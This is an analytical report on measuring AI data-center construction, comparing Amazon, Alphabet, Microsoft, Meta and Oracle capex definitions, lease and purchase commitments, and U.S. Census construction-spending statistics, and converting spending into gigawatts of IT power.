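Microsoft's capex figure counts what it buys in a quarter, even if it pays in a different one. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* lists capex of $45.2 billion for the same three months, including $7.4 billion of finance leases, and $39.4 billion of cash paid for property and equipment. Without the leases, Microsoft bought $37.8 billion of assets, so about $1.6 billion of the cash presumably paid for earlier purchases. Meta's unpaid bills for property rose from $7.1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to a copy of its accounts on edgar.tools, a site that republishes company filings. Its cash payments instead understated its 2025 purchases by about $2.2 billion.

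Leases cause the largest distortions. Suppose a company takes a data center on a 15-year finance lease worth $1.5 billion. Microsoft would count the whole $1.5 billion as capex in the quarter the lease begins. Meta (2026) counts only "principal payments on finance leases", which would average $25 million a quarter. Alphabet's published capex matches its cash purchases, so it would exclude the building. None of the three would count an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent.

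The effect is small for Meta. Fitzgerald puts its capex for the first nine months of 2026 at $85.8 billion, while the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, which counts only purchases of property and equipment, gives $83.1 billion.

### Four companies, July to September 2026

The capex figures below are for the quarter. The construction-in-progress figures come from the property notes in the latest annual reports of Amazon, Alphabet (as copied by edgar.tools) and Meta, so they are nine months older.

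| | Capex, and change in a year | What the figure counts | Construction in progress, end of 2025 (end of 2024) | Split of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7B, up 118% | Purchases plus finance leases | $71.7B ($46.6B) | Not stated; $51.1B was for its cloud division, AWS |
| Alphabet | $51.4B, up 114% | Cash purchases | $78.6B ($50.6B) | 65% servers and networking, 35% data centers |
| Microsoft | $45.2B, up 30% | Assets bought, plus new finance leases | No separate line | About three-quarters short-lived, mainly processors |
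| Meta | $34.9B, up 80% | Cash purchases plus finance-lease repayments | $50.5B ($26.8B) | Not stated |

Alphabet's percentages apply to technical infrastructure, which accounts for the vast majority of its spending.

When a company breaks down its capital spending, Epoch's cost model can convert each part into gigawatts separately. The table divides equipment spending by $26 billion per gigawatt and building spending by $12 billion per gigawatt. For Microsoft, it treats all short-lived assets as equipment and the rest as buildings.

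| Quarter | Equipment would fill | Buildings would house | Whole capex ÷ $38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, July–September 2026 | 1.28 GW | 1.50 GW | 1.35 GW |
| Microsoft, July–September 2026 | 1.30 GW | 0.94 GW | 1.19 GW |
| Microsoft, July–September 2025 | 0.67 GW | 1.45 GW | 0.92 GW |

A year earlier, Microsoft had spent $34.9 billion, about half of it on long-lived assets such as data centers, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). By 2026, its total spending had risen by 30%, but spending on long-lived assets had fallen from roughly $17.5 billion to $11.3 billion.

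Microsoft may be filling buildings it paid for earlier, but chips in rented halls, replacements for worn-out servers and higher memory prices would also raise equipment's share of spending. New leases also fell to $7.4 billion from the $11.1 billion that Converge Digest gives for the 2025 quarter, which could account for more than half of the drop in long-lived spending. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries". Late deliveries by landlords lower capex under Microsoft's definition.

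### From dollars to gigawatts

After the first-quarter results, the four companies' plans for 2026 totaled roughly $725 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 19 GW of IT power. Fitzgerald's total for their October plans is $720–740 billion, which would buy 18.9 to 19.5 GW at the same cost. At Epoch's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, Fitzgerald's total would buy 24 to 25 GW.

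Both results look too high compared with the 15.1 GW of total IT power at the 96 sites in Epoch's database, even allowing for the sites missing from it. The next table starts from the midpoint of the October plans and applies three corrections in turn.

| Correction | Spending left | Cost per GW | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $730B | $38B | 19.2 GW |
| Leave out Amazon's spending outside AWS | $653B | $38B | 17.2 GW |
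| Leave out the growth in unfinished assets | $576B | $38B | 15.2 GW |
| Assume that computing equipment costs 20% more | $576B | $43.2B | 13.3 GW |

The first correction removes spending outside AWS, such as warehouses and delivery vehicles. AWS accounted for 65% of Amazon's third-quarter capex on Fitzgerald's dollar figures, and the table applies that share to the year's $220 billion. Fitzgerald's text gives a share of over 73%, which would remove less. The remainder still includes ordinary cloud computing, offices and replacements for old servers, so the AI share is smaller still.

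The second deals with timing. Companies pay for some sites before they open, including deposits on equipment that takes years to arrive, and they paid for part of the sites opening this year earlier. These amounts cancel out only if spending is steady. In 2025 construction in progress grew by a combined $76.8 billion at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, and the table assumes the same growth for 2026. The calculation would also have to subtract any deposits that a company records outside construction in progress.

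Prices are the third problem. Epoch uses the same cost per watt for every site because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, but memory has become much more expensive. *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a forecast that prices of the two main types of memory would rise more than 50% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. AlphaSense also lists memory and storage costs among the reasons for Microsoft's spending. The 20% in the table is only an illustration. Epoch warns that costs vary widely with the hardware, the price a buyer negotiates, local labor and tax breaks.

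Rented buildings have the opposite effect and raise the capacity estimate. A company that installs its own chips in someone else's data center pays about $26 billion per gigawatt, and the landlord pays the other $12 billion. If a quarter of the new capacity were in such buildings, the average cost would fall to $35 billion per gigawatt and the uncorrected $730 billion would buy 20.9 GW. The same adjustment would raise the last row of the table from 13.3 to 14.3 GW. Because the other corrections outweigh this one, 19 GW is a loose upper bound in practice, but it isn't a strict limit.

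The arithmetic also assumes that the companies keep to their plans. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about as much as in the third. For individual companies, the implied change in spending is larger. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in three months, far above its record $51.4 billion. Amazon's plan leaves it only about $45 billion, down from $77.3 billion in the third quarter. That third-quarter figure was about $20 billion more than analysts had expected, so some payments may have come early, and a single quarter's capex is a poor measure of the pace of building.

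A total for four companies also leaves out part of the industry. Moody's expects those four plus Oracle and CoreWeave to spend $785 billion on capex in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers, planned $88.1 billion for the year, though some of that is presumably for rockets and satellites.

Oracle's capex understates its expansion because it builds almost no data centers and leases them from others, according to TrendForce's *CSPs Reshape Data Centers* (2026). Meta is also moving some construction off its books. It owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Capex excludes signed leases until they begin. Meta's signed leases that had not yet begun came to about $183 billion in March 2026, according to the note *Commitments and Contingencies*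 (2026) in its quarterly report. Adding landlords' capex to tenants' would include the leased buildings, but it would count a building twice wherever the tenant has a finance lease.

### What rising construction in progress means

Construction in progress grows when a company starts more buildings, but also when finished ones stand idle. If a company spends $12 billion a year on buildings that each take 12 months, and spreads the spending on each evenly over those months, the average dollar is spent six months before the building opens, so construction in progress is $6 billion.

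| | Construction spending a year | Average wait before use | Construction in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $12B | 6 months | $6B |
| The company builds twice as much | $24B | 6 months | $12B |
| Finished shells wait six months for power | $12B | 12 months | $12B |
| Building costs rise by 20% | $14.4B | 6 months | $7.2B |

A company's construction-in-progress balance can double because it is building more or because its buildings are waiting for power. Dividing the balance by annual construction spending distinguishes the two cases. If the ratio starts at 0.5, it stays there when construction spending has also doubled, and rises to 1 when spending is flat and the buildings are waiting. However, most companies publish only total capital spending, which includes servers, and servers normally stay in construction in progress for much less time than buildings. A company that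 buys many more servers can therefore show a falling ratio while its empty shells accumulate.

Construction in progress rose in 2025 by 54% at Amazon, 55% at Alphabet and 88% at Meta. The original cost of property already in use grew by 33% at each company. Unfinished assets therefore made up a growing share of the total, which rapid expansion would cause even without delays.

Growth in construction in progress is better compared with growth in capex. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. They spent slightly more than that in the first nine months of 2025. If fourth-quarter spending only matched the third quarter's, the 2025 total would be almost 50% above 2024. Construction in progress at Amazon and Alphabet grew only a little faster than that, so their accounts give no clear sign of a growing stock of idle buildings. Meta's balance grew much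 faster than the group's spending, which could mean longer waits or just that Meta expanded faster than the other three.

Even a serious problem might not show up in a company's accounts. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in January 2025, according to Epoch. Money already spent on a paused building normally stays in construction in progress unless the company writes it off, but Microsoft's property note has no line for construction in progress. The costs of Project Jupiter's unpowered buildings would normally be on the books of the developer, STACK, not Oracle's.

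## Leases and purchases signed but not yet on the balance sheet

Oracle will be a tenant at Project Jupiter, so it would normally disclose the rent only in a note to its accounts until STACK hands over the buildings. The five hyperscalers, including Oracle, now disclose about $1.3 trillion of future lease payments in such notes, compared with the roughly $730 billion that the other four plan to spend on capex in 2026.

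### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

A lease gives a tenant the right to control a particular asset, such as a building, for a set period. It is a finance lease if it amounts to buying on credit, for example when it covers most of the asset's useful life or the tenant is reasonably certain to buy the asset at the end. Any other lease is an operating lease.

Whether a lease counts as a finance lease or an operating lease depends partly on an estimate of the building's useful life. Companies usually classify a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of that life. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years, so a 15-year lease now covers only 60% of the building's life instead of all of it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* quotes the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that more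 of its future data-center leases will be operating leases as a result. Of its leases, Microsoft includes only finance leases in capex, so its reported capex will be lower even if it rents the same buildings.

A lease commences on the day the landlord makes the asset available to the tenant. From then on, the tenant records an asset and a liability for both operating and finance leases. Before then, the tenant has nothing to use, so US rules keep the contract off its balance sheet. The tenant instead describes it in a note as a lease that has "not yet commenced".

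The note and the balance sheet also measure a lease differently. If a company agrees to pay $100 million a year for 15 years, the note shows the full $1.5 billion. When the lease commences, the company records the present value of those payments, about $1.04 billion at a 5% interest rate. Adding the note's figure to a company's debt therefore overstates what it owes.

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as servers, electricity or cloud computing. It also stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Companies report these commitments separately from leases, though often in the same note.

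### From $662 billion to $1.3 trillion

Moody's counted $662 billion of uncommenced leases at the five companies at the end of 2025, up from $231 billion a year earlier (*Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, 2026). Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* put the total at $1.09 trillion by August 2026, nearly four times the lease liabilities on the companies' balance sheets. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer on the financial website Second Order, put it at $1.304 trillion after the autumn filings.

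| | Summer 2026 | 30 September 2026 | What the leases cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1B | See below | Mainly data centers, for 1 to 20 years |
| Meta | $279.0B | $355.7B | Data centers, networks and energy equipment, for up to 30 years |
| Oracle | $260B | See below | Almost all data centers, generally for 15 to 19 years |
| Amazon | $137.2B | $164.9B | Also warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles |
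| Alphabet | $85.2B | $130.5B | Mostly data centers and energy, for 1 to 26 years |

The summer figures are for the end of June, except Oracle's, which is for the end of May. Subtracting the three known autumn figures from Sean's total leaves about $653 billion for Microsoft and Oracle together, $64 billion more than in the summer. Microsoft's uncommenced leases more than tripled in the year after June 2025, when it reported $92.7 billion.

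Meta's total rose fastest in dollars. It was $35.3 billion in March 2025 and $58.1 billion that September, according to the data site opencapital.sh.

| End of | Meta's uncommenced leases | Change in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About $104B | +$46B |
| March 2026 | $182.9B | +$79B |
| June 2026 | $279.0B | +$96B |
| September 2026 | $355.7B | +$77B |

Meta signed $68 billion of data-center leases in July, nearly all of the last increase. Some press reports add these to the June total and give $347 billion. 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal, gives that sum as the end-of-June figure. Comparing it with September's $355.7 billion would wrongly suggest that Meta had almost stopped signing leases.

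The quarterly change is a net figure. New leases raise the total, and leases that commence or that the company cancels drop out of it, so a finished building has the same effect as an abandoned one. Delays make the total larger because late buildings stay in it. Microsoft's landlords were late in delivering capacity in 2026, so some of the $329.1 billion may have been for halls that it had expected to be using by then.

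### Why purchase commitments do not compare

The same five companies have made about $1.9 trillion of other purchase commitments, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari*. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) summarizes the autumn filings, which account for most of the total.

| 30 September 2026 | Commitments | Orders the company could cancel | Contracts with variable amounts |
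|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924.4B | Includes open purchase orders | Counted at the maximum |
| Meta | $454.5B | Excluded | Counted at the minimum |
| Amazon | $159.6B for property and equipment, plus $94.8B for energy, content and software | Generally excluded | Counted at the minimum |

If Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each signed a contract to buy between $2 billion and $5 billion of servers, Alphabet would report $5 billion, while Meta and Amazon would each report $2 billion. Differences like this make it impossible to tell from the totals how much more Alphabet has ordered than Amazon. Microsoft gave no total for September, so Bloomberg used the June figure from its annual report.

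The commitments also cover things other than data centers, such as consumer hardware at Meta and content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon. Much of the money is due years from now. Alphabet expects to pay $213.4 billion of its total within 12 months, but its supply agreements for technical infrastructure run through 2032.

Amazon's note lists $14 billion of property and equipment commitments due in the last quarter of 2026, about a third of the roughly $45 billion of capex that the company's plan implies for that quarter. The rest is presumably orders that Amazon could cancel and equipment it buys at short notice. Low commitments are therefore weak evidence that a company plans to build little.

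Some published totals are larger because they include more companies. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $3 trillion in leases and purchases for the five hyperscalers plus Nvidia and Broadcom. The Wall Street Journal reached a similar total for nine companies, and 9fin, a debt-market news service, gives $2.7 trillion for a comparable group.

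Adding chipmakers' commitments to those of their customers counts some spending twice. If Meta orders $10 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips, and Nvidia orders $2 billion of memory to make those chips, the total rises by $12 billion, but Meta will pay only $10 billion, which includes the cost of the memory. Cloud contracts cause a similar problem because a company that buys computing from Oracle reports a purchase commitment, and Oracle may report a lease for the building that will supply it.

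### From lease dollars to gigawatts

If an analyst knows the rent, a lease commitment can be converted into power:

IT power in kW = commitment ÷ (monthly rent per kW × 12 × years)

Companies do not publish their rents, but Meta's filings on Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, allow an estimate. Meta will pay about $12.3 billion over an initial four-year term, or $3.08 billion a year. It has also guaranteed the buildings' value up to about $28 billion, close to the $27 billion of bonds that 金融界 says the project's owners sold to pay for construction. If the buildings cost $28 billion, the annual rent is 11% of that.

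Annual rent at 11% of Epoch AI's building cost of $12 billion per gigawatt would be $1.32 billion per gigawatt, or $110 per kW-month. Tenants normally pay for electricity and their own servers on top of this.

Oracle's leases are the easiest to convert, because almost all of them are for data centers and their terms fall in a narrow range. The table applies the formula to Oracle's $260 billion in leases, then repeats it with a 50% higher rent to allow for expensive locations and landlords with higher financing costs.

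| Average rent per kW-month | 15-year leases | 19-year leases |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 13.1 GW | 10.4 GW |
| $165 | 8.8 GW | 6.9 GW |

The results are equivalent to 8 to 16 campuses the size of Abilene, but they would be lower if rents rose each year. A 15-year lease that starts at $110 and rises 3% a year averages $136, which reduces the top-left figure from 13.1 to 10.6 GW.

The length of the lease has the largest effect when it is unknown. An analyst who assumed that Hyperion's $12.3 billion covered 15 years would get 0.6 GW. With the actual term of four years, the answer is 2.3 GW. (The 2.3 GW is not independent evidence of Hyperion's size, since the $110 rent came from the same lease.)

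At a rent of $110 per kilowatt per month and a 15-year term, the five companies' $1.3 trillion would pay for 66 GW, over four times the IT power at all the sites in Epoch's database. Some of these leases start as late as 2036, which could explain part of the gap, but the 66 GW figure is still unreliable. It would be lower if rents are higher or if some of the leases are for warehouses or energy equipment, and higher if some have short initial terms like Hyperion's.

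### Leases that include servers

Each dollar would cover much less power still if the servers were rented too. If a neocloud recovered Epoch's $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking over five years and charged the same $110 for the building, it would need about $543 per kW-month, before any interest or profit on the servers.

| What $100 billion would rent | Power |
|---|---|
| Buildings only, for 15 years at $110 | 5.1 GW |
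| Buildings and servers, for 5 years at $543 | 3.1 GW |

The second contract provides less power and lasts a third as long, so each dollar buys about a fifth as many gigawatt-years.

A company will generally report a contract with a neocloud as a lease if the contract gives it control of particular servers. If the neocloud can run the work on any machines it chooses, the contract is a purchase of services.

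Meta's uncommenced leases probably include few servers. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* note for March 2026 lists data centers, colocation space and network infrastructure under leases, and cloud capacity from other companies under separate purchase commitments. Microsoft describes its leases only as "primarily for datacenters", with terms as short as one year, so its contract with Nebius at Vineland could be counted as either a lease or a purchase commitment. If Microsoft's leases include many servers, using the rent for a building alone to convert their $329.1 billion total into capacity would greatly overstate how much Microsoft has secured.

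### What the notes leave out

The notes give a total, a range of start dates and a range of terms. Microsoft's leases could start in any fiscal year from 2027 to 2034. The notes do not list individual sites, landlords or megawatts, so an outsider usually cannot match a lease to a building in a satellite image. Developers' financing sometimes reveals these details, because developers often borrow to build for a particular tenant. 9fin, for example, reported that the developer QTS was about to raise debt for Microsoft's latest site.

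Companies also disclose little about their exit rights. BTW Media notes that some of Microsoft's arrangements still depend on contractual conditions, and the company does not say how much of the $329.1 billion those arrangements represent. According to Axios, companies could in theory renegotiate even firm contracts.

Options to renew can make a commitment look much smaller than what the tenant will probably pay. A company counts rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. Meta can extend its Hyperion leases to a total of 20 years. At the initial rent, that would cost about $62 billion, five times the $12.3 billion in the note. Alphabet's totals can instead be too high. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Alphabet's 2025 figure included the price of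 an option to buy because the company was reasonably certain to use it.

Landlords accept short lease terms partly because tenants guarantee the value of the buildings. Under a residual value guarantee, a tenant that leaves pays the landlord the difference if the building's market value is below an agreed threshold. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion covers the first 16 years, with a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

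If the threshold has fallen to $24 billion when Meta leaves and the buildings are worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion on top of the rent it had paid. If the buildings were worth $26 billion, it would owe nothing. Meta considers a payment unlikely and has recorded no liability for it. Moody's points out that a company that thinks it will probably renew, but is not reasonably certain, can leave both the later rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it will have to pay one or the other unless the buildings keep their value.

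In its *Commitments and Contingencies* note for the end of 2025, Alphabet disclosed up to $5.7 billion of guarantees to help suppliers buy equipment for power plants whose electricity it plans to buy.

### Future debt or flexible capacity

Moody's adds a lease to its measure of a company's debt once the lease commences. It expects that measure to rise substantially over the next few years, though higher earnings should offset part of the increase. Moody's analyst David Gonzales told Lichtenberg that the companies had not avoided a liability but had not yet received the service that triggers it. S&P Global, another rating agency, already includes Oracle's $260 billion in its debt forecast for the company.

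Tenants, by contrast, benefit from short leases because computing equipment lasts four to six years. When the machines wear out, a company can either replace them or leave. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft declined to comment on the Moody's analysis, but Meta's four-year terms at Hyperion are consistent with using leases to preserve that choice.

How much flexibility a lease provides depends on what it costs to leave. A guarantee like Meta's costs little while other companies want the building. If demand for AI computing fell, many tenants would want to leave at once, but buildings would lose value and the guarantees would cost the most. Moody's also argues that leasing reduces flexibility in one respect, because a company cannot sell or borrow against a building it rents.

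Oracle has less flexibility than Meta because its leases generally run for 15 to 19 years. It has warned investors that the leases' length and pricing may not match its customer contracts, which could leave it paying for unused data centers.

Morgan Stanley's analysts point out that developers can borrow against a long lease from a hyperscaler and build before the tenant pays anything. A signed lease is therefore useful for tracking construction mainly because it is good evidence that a project can raise money. Many projects in grid queues lack such evidence. The lease does not give the developer a grid connection, a permit or a transformer, and the landlord's lenders still bear the risk that the building will be late.

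## Government statistics on construction spending

The U.S. Census Bureau estimates the value of construction work done in the United States each month. This measure, called value put in place, covers materials, labor, design, overhead, the contractor's profit, and the interest and taxes that a private owner pays during construction. It counts work in the month it is done, regardless of when the project began or when the owner pays. A $1.2 billion building that takes two years therefore adds an average of $50 million a month. Leases and purchase commitments, by contrast, are promises to pay for work that contractors may do years later.

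The U.S. Census Bureau's *Construction Spending* report covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each month's figures normally come out on the first working day of the month after next, so October's appeared on December 1.

### How the Bureau makes its estimates

The U.S. Census Bureau draws the sample for its *Construction Spending* report from lists of projects compiled by Dodge Data & Analytics, a construction-data company. The Bureau selects every private nonresidential project worth $100 million or more, so any large AI site on Dodge's lists should be in the sample. It selects half of the projects worth $10 million to $100 million and a smaller share of cheaper ones. Among offices, the group that includes data centers, it picks one in eight projects worth $2 million to $5 million and counts each eight times.

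The Bureau asks the owner of each selected project to report its total cost, its start date and the value of work done each month until completion. Answering is voluntary. In 2025, owners responded for an average of only 17.9% of private nonresidential projects, and the Bureau had to estimate 77.8% of the value. An analysis of responses from 2015 to 2017 found that they covered a smaller share of the value for projects of $10 million or more than for smaller projects, so nonresponse may be a worse problem for data centers.

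When a project's owner doesn't report, the Bureau estimates the month's spending from the typical progress of similar projects that did. For example, the owner of a $1 billion data center might give its cost and start date, then stop replying. If projects of similar cost and age completed 5% of their value this month, the Bureau enters $50 million. It then raises all private nonresidential estimates by 25% to allow for projects missing from Dodge's lists, and lowers them by 1% for duplicates. The data center adds about $62 million to the month's total, or $743 million to the annual rate, before seasonal adjustment.

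The Bureau enters that $50 million even if work on the site has stopped. If most owners of large data centers do not reply, the statistics will miss many delays that a satellite image would show. The method groups projects by cost and age, regardless of building type, so it will record data-center spending too late if data centers go up faster than other projects of the same cost.

### Annual rates and seasonal adjustment

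Builders do less work in winter, so the U.S. Census Bureau adjusts each month's spending for the usual seasonal pattern and multiplies by 12 to get an annual rate. *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026) shows the effect in its figures for private office construction.

| Private offices, including data centers | August 2025 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done in the month | $7.89B | $7.27B | −8% |
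| Seasonally adjusted annual rate | $89.3B | $91.2B | +2% |

An annual rate is what a year's spending would be if the month's pace continued. The record rate of $105.2 billion for data centers in October 2026 means about $8.8 billion of work that month. Articles sometimes confuse annual rates with monthly spending. Building Design+Construction's *U.S. data center construction costs for 2026* (2026), citing Bank of America, reports spending of $40 billion "for the month" of June 2025, but that figure is an annual rate, about 12 times the month's spending.

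### What the data-center line includes

The U.S. Census Bureau classifies data centers under private offices, alongside "general" and "financial" offices. Its *Definitions of Construction* describes them as buildings that contain the hardware for storing, processing and transmitting digital information. It also specifies how to classify a site's other costs.

| Cost | Where the Bureau counts it |
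|---|---|
| Site preparation, building, design | Data centers |
| Electrical work, central air-conditioning, emergency backup power | Data centers |
| Power plants, substations, transformers, transmission lines, gas pipelines | Power |
| Land | Not construction |
| Racks and servers | Not construction |
| Repairs and maintenance | Not construction |

Chillers and cooling towers presumably count as central air-conditioning, while the coolant plates inside a rack are presumably excluded along with the rack. *Data center construction spending surged in July* (Phillips 2026) describes the line as covering only the warehouse-like "shells". That is too narrow, because the line also includes backup generators and electrical work, which are a large part of the cost of a data center.

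The definitions list transformers and substations under power but count electrical installations and utility connections as part of constructing a building. A substation on a data-center campus could therefore fall in either category. The definitions also list "computer centers" under general offices, so some older or smaller data centers may be counted there.

The Census Bureau's data-center line covers only private projects, and the Bureau classifies a project by who owns it during construction. The line could therefore leave out sites such as Project Jupiter, where a county may hold the formal title. The amount misclassified as public was probably small in 2025, since spending on public offices of all kinds was at an annual rate of only $16.3 billion in December, down 2.6% from a year earlier.

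### From $1.64 billion to $105.2 billion

The data-center series goes back to January 2014, but the Census Bureau did not publish it separately until July 1, 2024, after giving notice in its previous monthly release (U.S. Census Bureau (2024)). Until then, the data-center boom was hidden in the office total. Private office spending had fallen only 1.7% in a year, but the Associated General Contractors of America (2024), a trade group that had asked for the split, pointed out that data-center spending had risen 69% while spending on other private offices had fallen 18.5%.

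| Month | Annual rate | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | $1.64B | |
| January 2021 | $9.26B | |
| May 2024, first published separately | $27B | +69% |
| April 2026, before the July 2026 revision | $50.7B | +28% |
| August 2026 | $84.95B | +73% |
| October 2026 | $105.2B | +94% |

The 2014 and October 2026 figures come from *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026), and the 2021 and August 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*. The May 2024 rate comes from *Diving Deeper Into Construction Spending*, published by NAIOP, a commercial real-estate association.

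Growth was much slower for a while. The first figures for October 2025 showed an 18.4% increase in a year, according to The Real Deal's *Data center spending surges as AI demand reshapes construction* (2026). The figure for April 2026 was 28%, according to Contractor's *Data Center Investments Boost Nonresidential Construction Despite Private Sector Decline*. Spending then rose by at least 8% in each of the five months to October, according to Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October*. Spending on private offices other than data centers is shrinking, and data centers now account for over two-thirds of the total.

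The Bureau cautions that a trend in a single category can take up to eight months to establish. Sampling error is too small to explain five such increases in a row, but the Bureau's estimates for owners who did not reply could change the size of the rise.

### Why sources disagree about when data centers overtook offices

Each monthly release revises the previous two months. Phillips reported a rate of just over $75 billion for July 2026, up nearly 60% in a year. A month later the figure was about $79 billion, up 65%, according to the numbers in Tom's Hardware.

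The Bureau makes a larger revision every July, when it releases the data for May. Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the 2026 revision changed unadjusted figures back to January 2024 and adjusted ones back to January 2019. It changed the office figures substantially. In February 2026 the Bureau put private office spending for August 2025 at an annual rate of $89.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's later figures for the same month, $49.05 billion for data centers and a 47% share of the total, imply about $104 billion, or 17% more. The Bureau's published margin of error for private offices is only about 2.5% either way because it covers sampling error but not missing replies.

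The revision explains most of the disagreement in the press. Building Design+Construction's *Data center construction spending outpaces office market for the first time* uses the old figures and has data centers passing offices in December 2025. With the revised figures, Peck's chart shows data centers passing general offices in April 2025, while Tom's Hardware has them ahead in every month since September 2025. These can both be right, because general offices were at nearly $51 billion in August 2025, slightly above data centers. Data centers must have taken the lead in the spring, lost it by August and regained it in September.

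The revision also makes the 28% growth in April 2026 hard to compare with October's 94%. The April release put spending at $50.7 billion, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reports a $49.7 billion increase since the start of the year, so spending was already about $55.5 billion then. Growth was still slower on the revised figures, at 36% in May.

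October's record is also preliminary. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Press Release Dates for 2026 & 2027*, the November figures are due on January 4, 2027, and the May figures on July 1. The July release should reopen the figures for all of 2025 and 2026 to revision.

### Converting the spending to gigawatts

Epoch AI estimates that the building, land and utility works cost $12 billion per gigawatt. Dividing $105.2 billion by that figure gives about 8.8 GW of IT power a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time. The 10%, 20% and one-quarter adjustments are illustrative.

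| Assumption | Spending a year | Cost per GW | IT power a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $105.2B | $12B | 8.8 GW |
| Land and outside utility works are 10% of Epoch's cost | $105.2B | $10.8B | 9.7 GW |
| Building costs are 20% higher | $105.2B | $14.4B | 7.3 GW |
| Construction is 20% of a site's total cost of $38B per GW | $105.2B | $7.6B | 13.8 GW |
| A quarter of the spending is on non-AI sites | $78.9B | $12B | 6.6 GW |
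| Dodge's lists miss no data centers | $84.2B | $12B | 7.0 GW |

The 20% share of total cost in the fourth row is the estimate that Phillips cites, but the share is almost a third in Epoch's figures. This difference changes the answer by 5 GW. The last row removes the 25% that the Bureau adds for missing projects. The Bureau adds the same percentage for every kind of private nonresidential building, but Dodge is much less likely to miss a billion-dollar data center than a small shop, so the increase may be too large for data centers.

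Price rises also inflate the growth rate. The U.S. Census Bureau stopped publishing an inflation-adjusted series in 2003, according to its *Latest News*. Our World in Data's *Monthly spending on data center construction in the United States* (2026) adjusts for inflation using the average of two official price indexes, one for new industrial buildings and one for new warehouses. This follows the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP. But a warehouse has little of the electrical and cooling equipment found in a data center, so the indexes may miss price rises caused by shortages of that equipment. If data-center construction had become 10% more expensive in a year, the 94% increase would be 76% in real terms.

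As with capex, much of the spending on sites that opened in 2026 came earlier, when the rate was lower. At the August 2025 rate of $49 billion, the same division gives 4.1 GW a year.

### How well the series tracks AI building

Unlike the other evidence, the series covers the whole country, including sites that no analyst has found. It counts a project once, however many companies announce it, and announcements and grid requests do not affect it until work begins. It has also moved in the same direction as equipment sales, such as Vertiv's, which grew 55% organically in the third quarter of 2026.

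The Census Bureau's figure for data-center spending is hard to reconcile with company accounts. In the third quarter Alphabet spent about $18 billion on data centers and Microsoft spent $11.3 billion on long-lived assets. Together that is $117 billion at an annual rate, more than the Bureau's October figure for all private data centers in the country. The company figures include land and sites abroad, and Microsoft's include finance leases on buildings that others may have finished earlier. The Bureau also counts some power equipment in other categories. These differences could explain the gap, but so could an undercount by the Bureau, and the published figures do not show which matters more.

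The Census Bureau's figure for data-center construction spending does not separate AI from other computing, such as cloud storage and video streaming. It also includes alterations, so refitting an old hall for liquid cooling adds to spending without adding a building. Federal law keeps owners' replies confidential, and the Bureau publishes state figures only once a year and for selected categories. Outsiders cannot use the figure to check a particular company's claim or to learn how many megawatts the spending pays for.

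The competing private firms Dodge and ConstructConnect estimate the value of projects started each month, which can show a turning point before spending changes. But NAIOP's *Looking for Clues About Construction Activity* warns that no simple formula converts starts into value put in place, and that the two firms often disagree even on whether starts rose or fell.

Official construction figures in other countries tend to be less specific. Eurostat's monthly index of construction output separates buildings from civil engineering, and Britain's Office for National Statistics groups offices with other private commercial work in its monthly output figures. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes data centers' metered electricity use, which measures how much the finished sites are used but not how much is being built.

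## Commercial trackers and why their totals differ

Outsiders cannot break the Census Bureau's figure down into sites or megawatts, so grid planners, lenders and equipment makers turn to private firms that count data centers one by one. These firms often disagree. In August 2026, two large property brokers, CBRE and JLL, reported 7.5 GW and 66 GW respectively of capacity under construction in North America.

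### Who counts and who pays

CBRE and JLL earn fees for arranging leases, sales and loans, and they publish free reports that advertise their knowledge of the market. Brokers see rents and lease terms that few outsiders see, but they also earn more when companies build and lease more. In JLL's *North America Data Center Report* for the end of 2025, Batson (2026) cites a 1% vacancy rate to answer fears of a bubble. JLL warns that it has not independently verified its sources.

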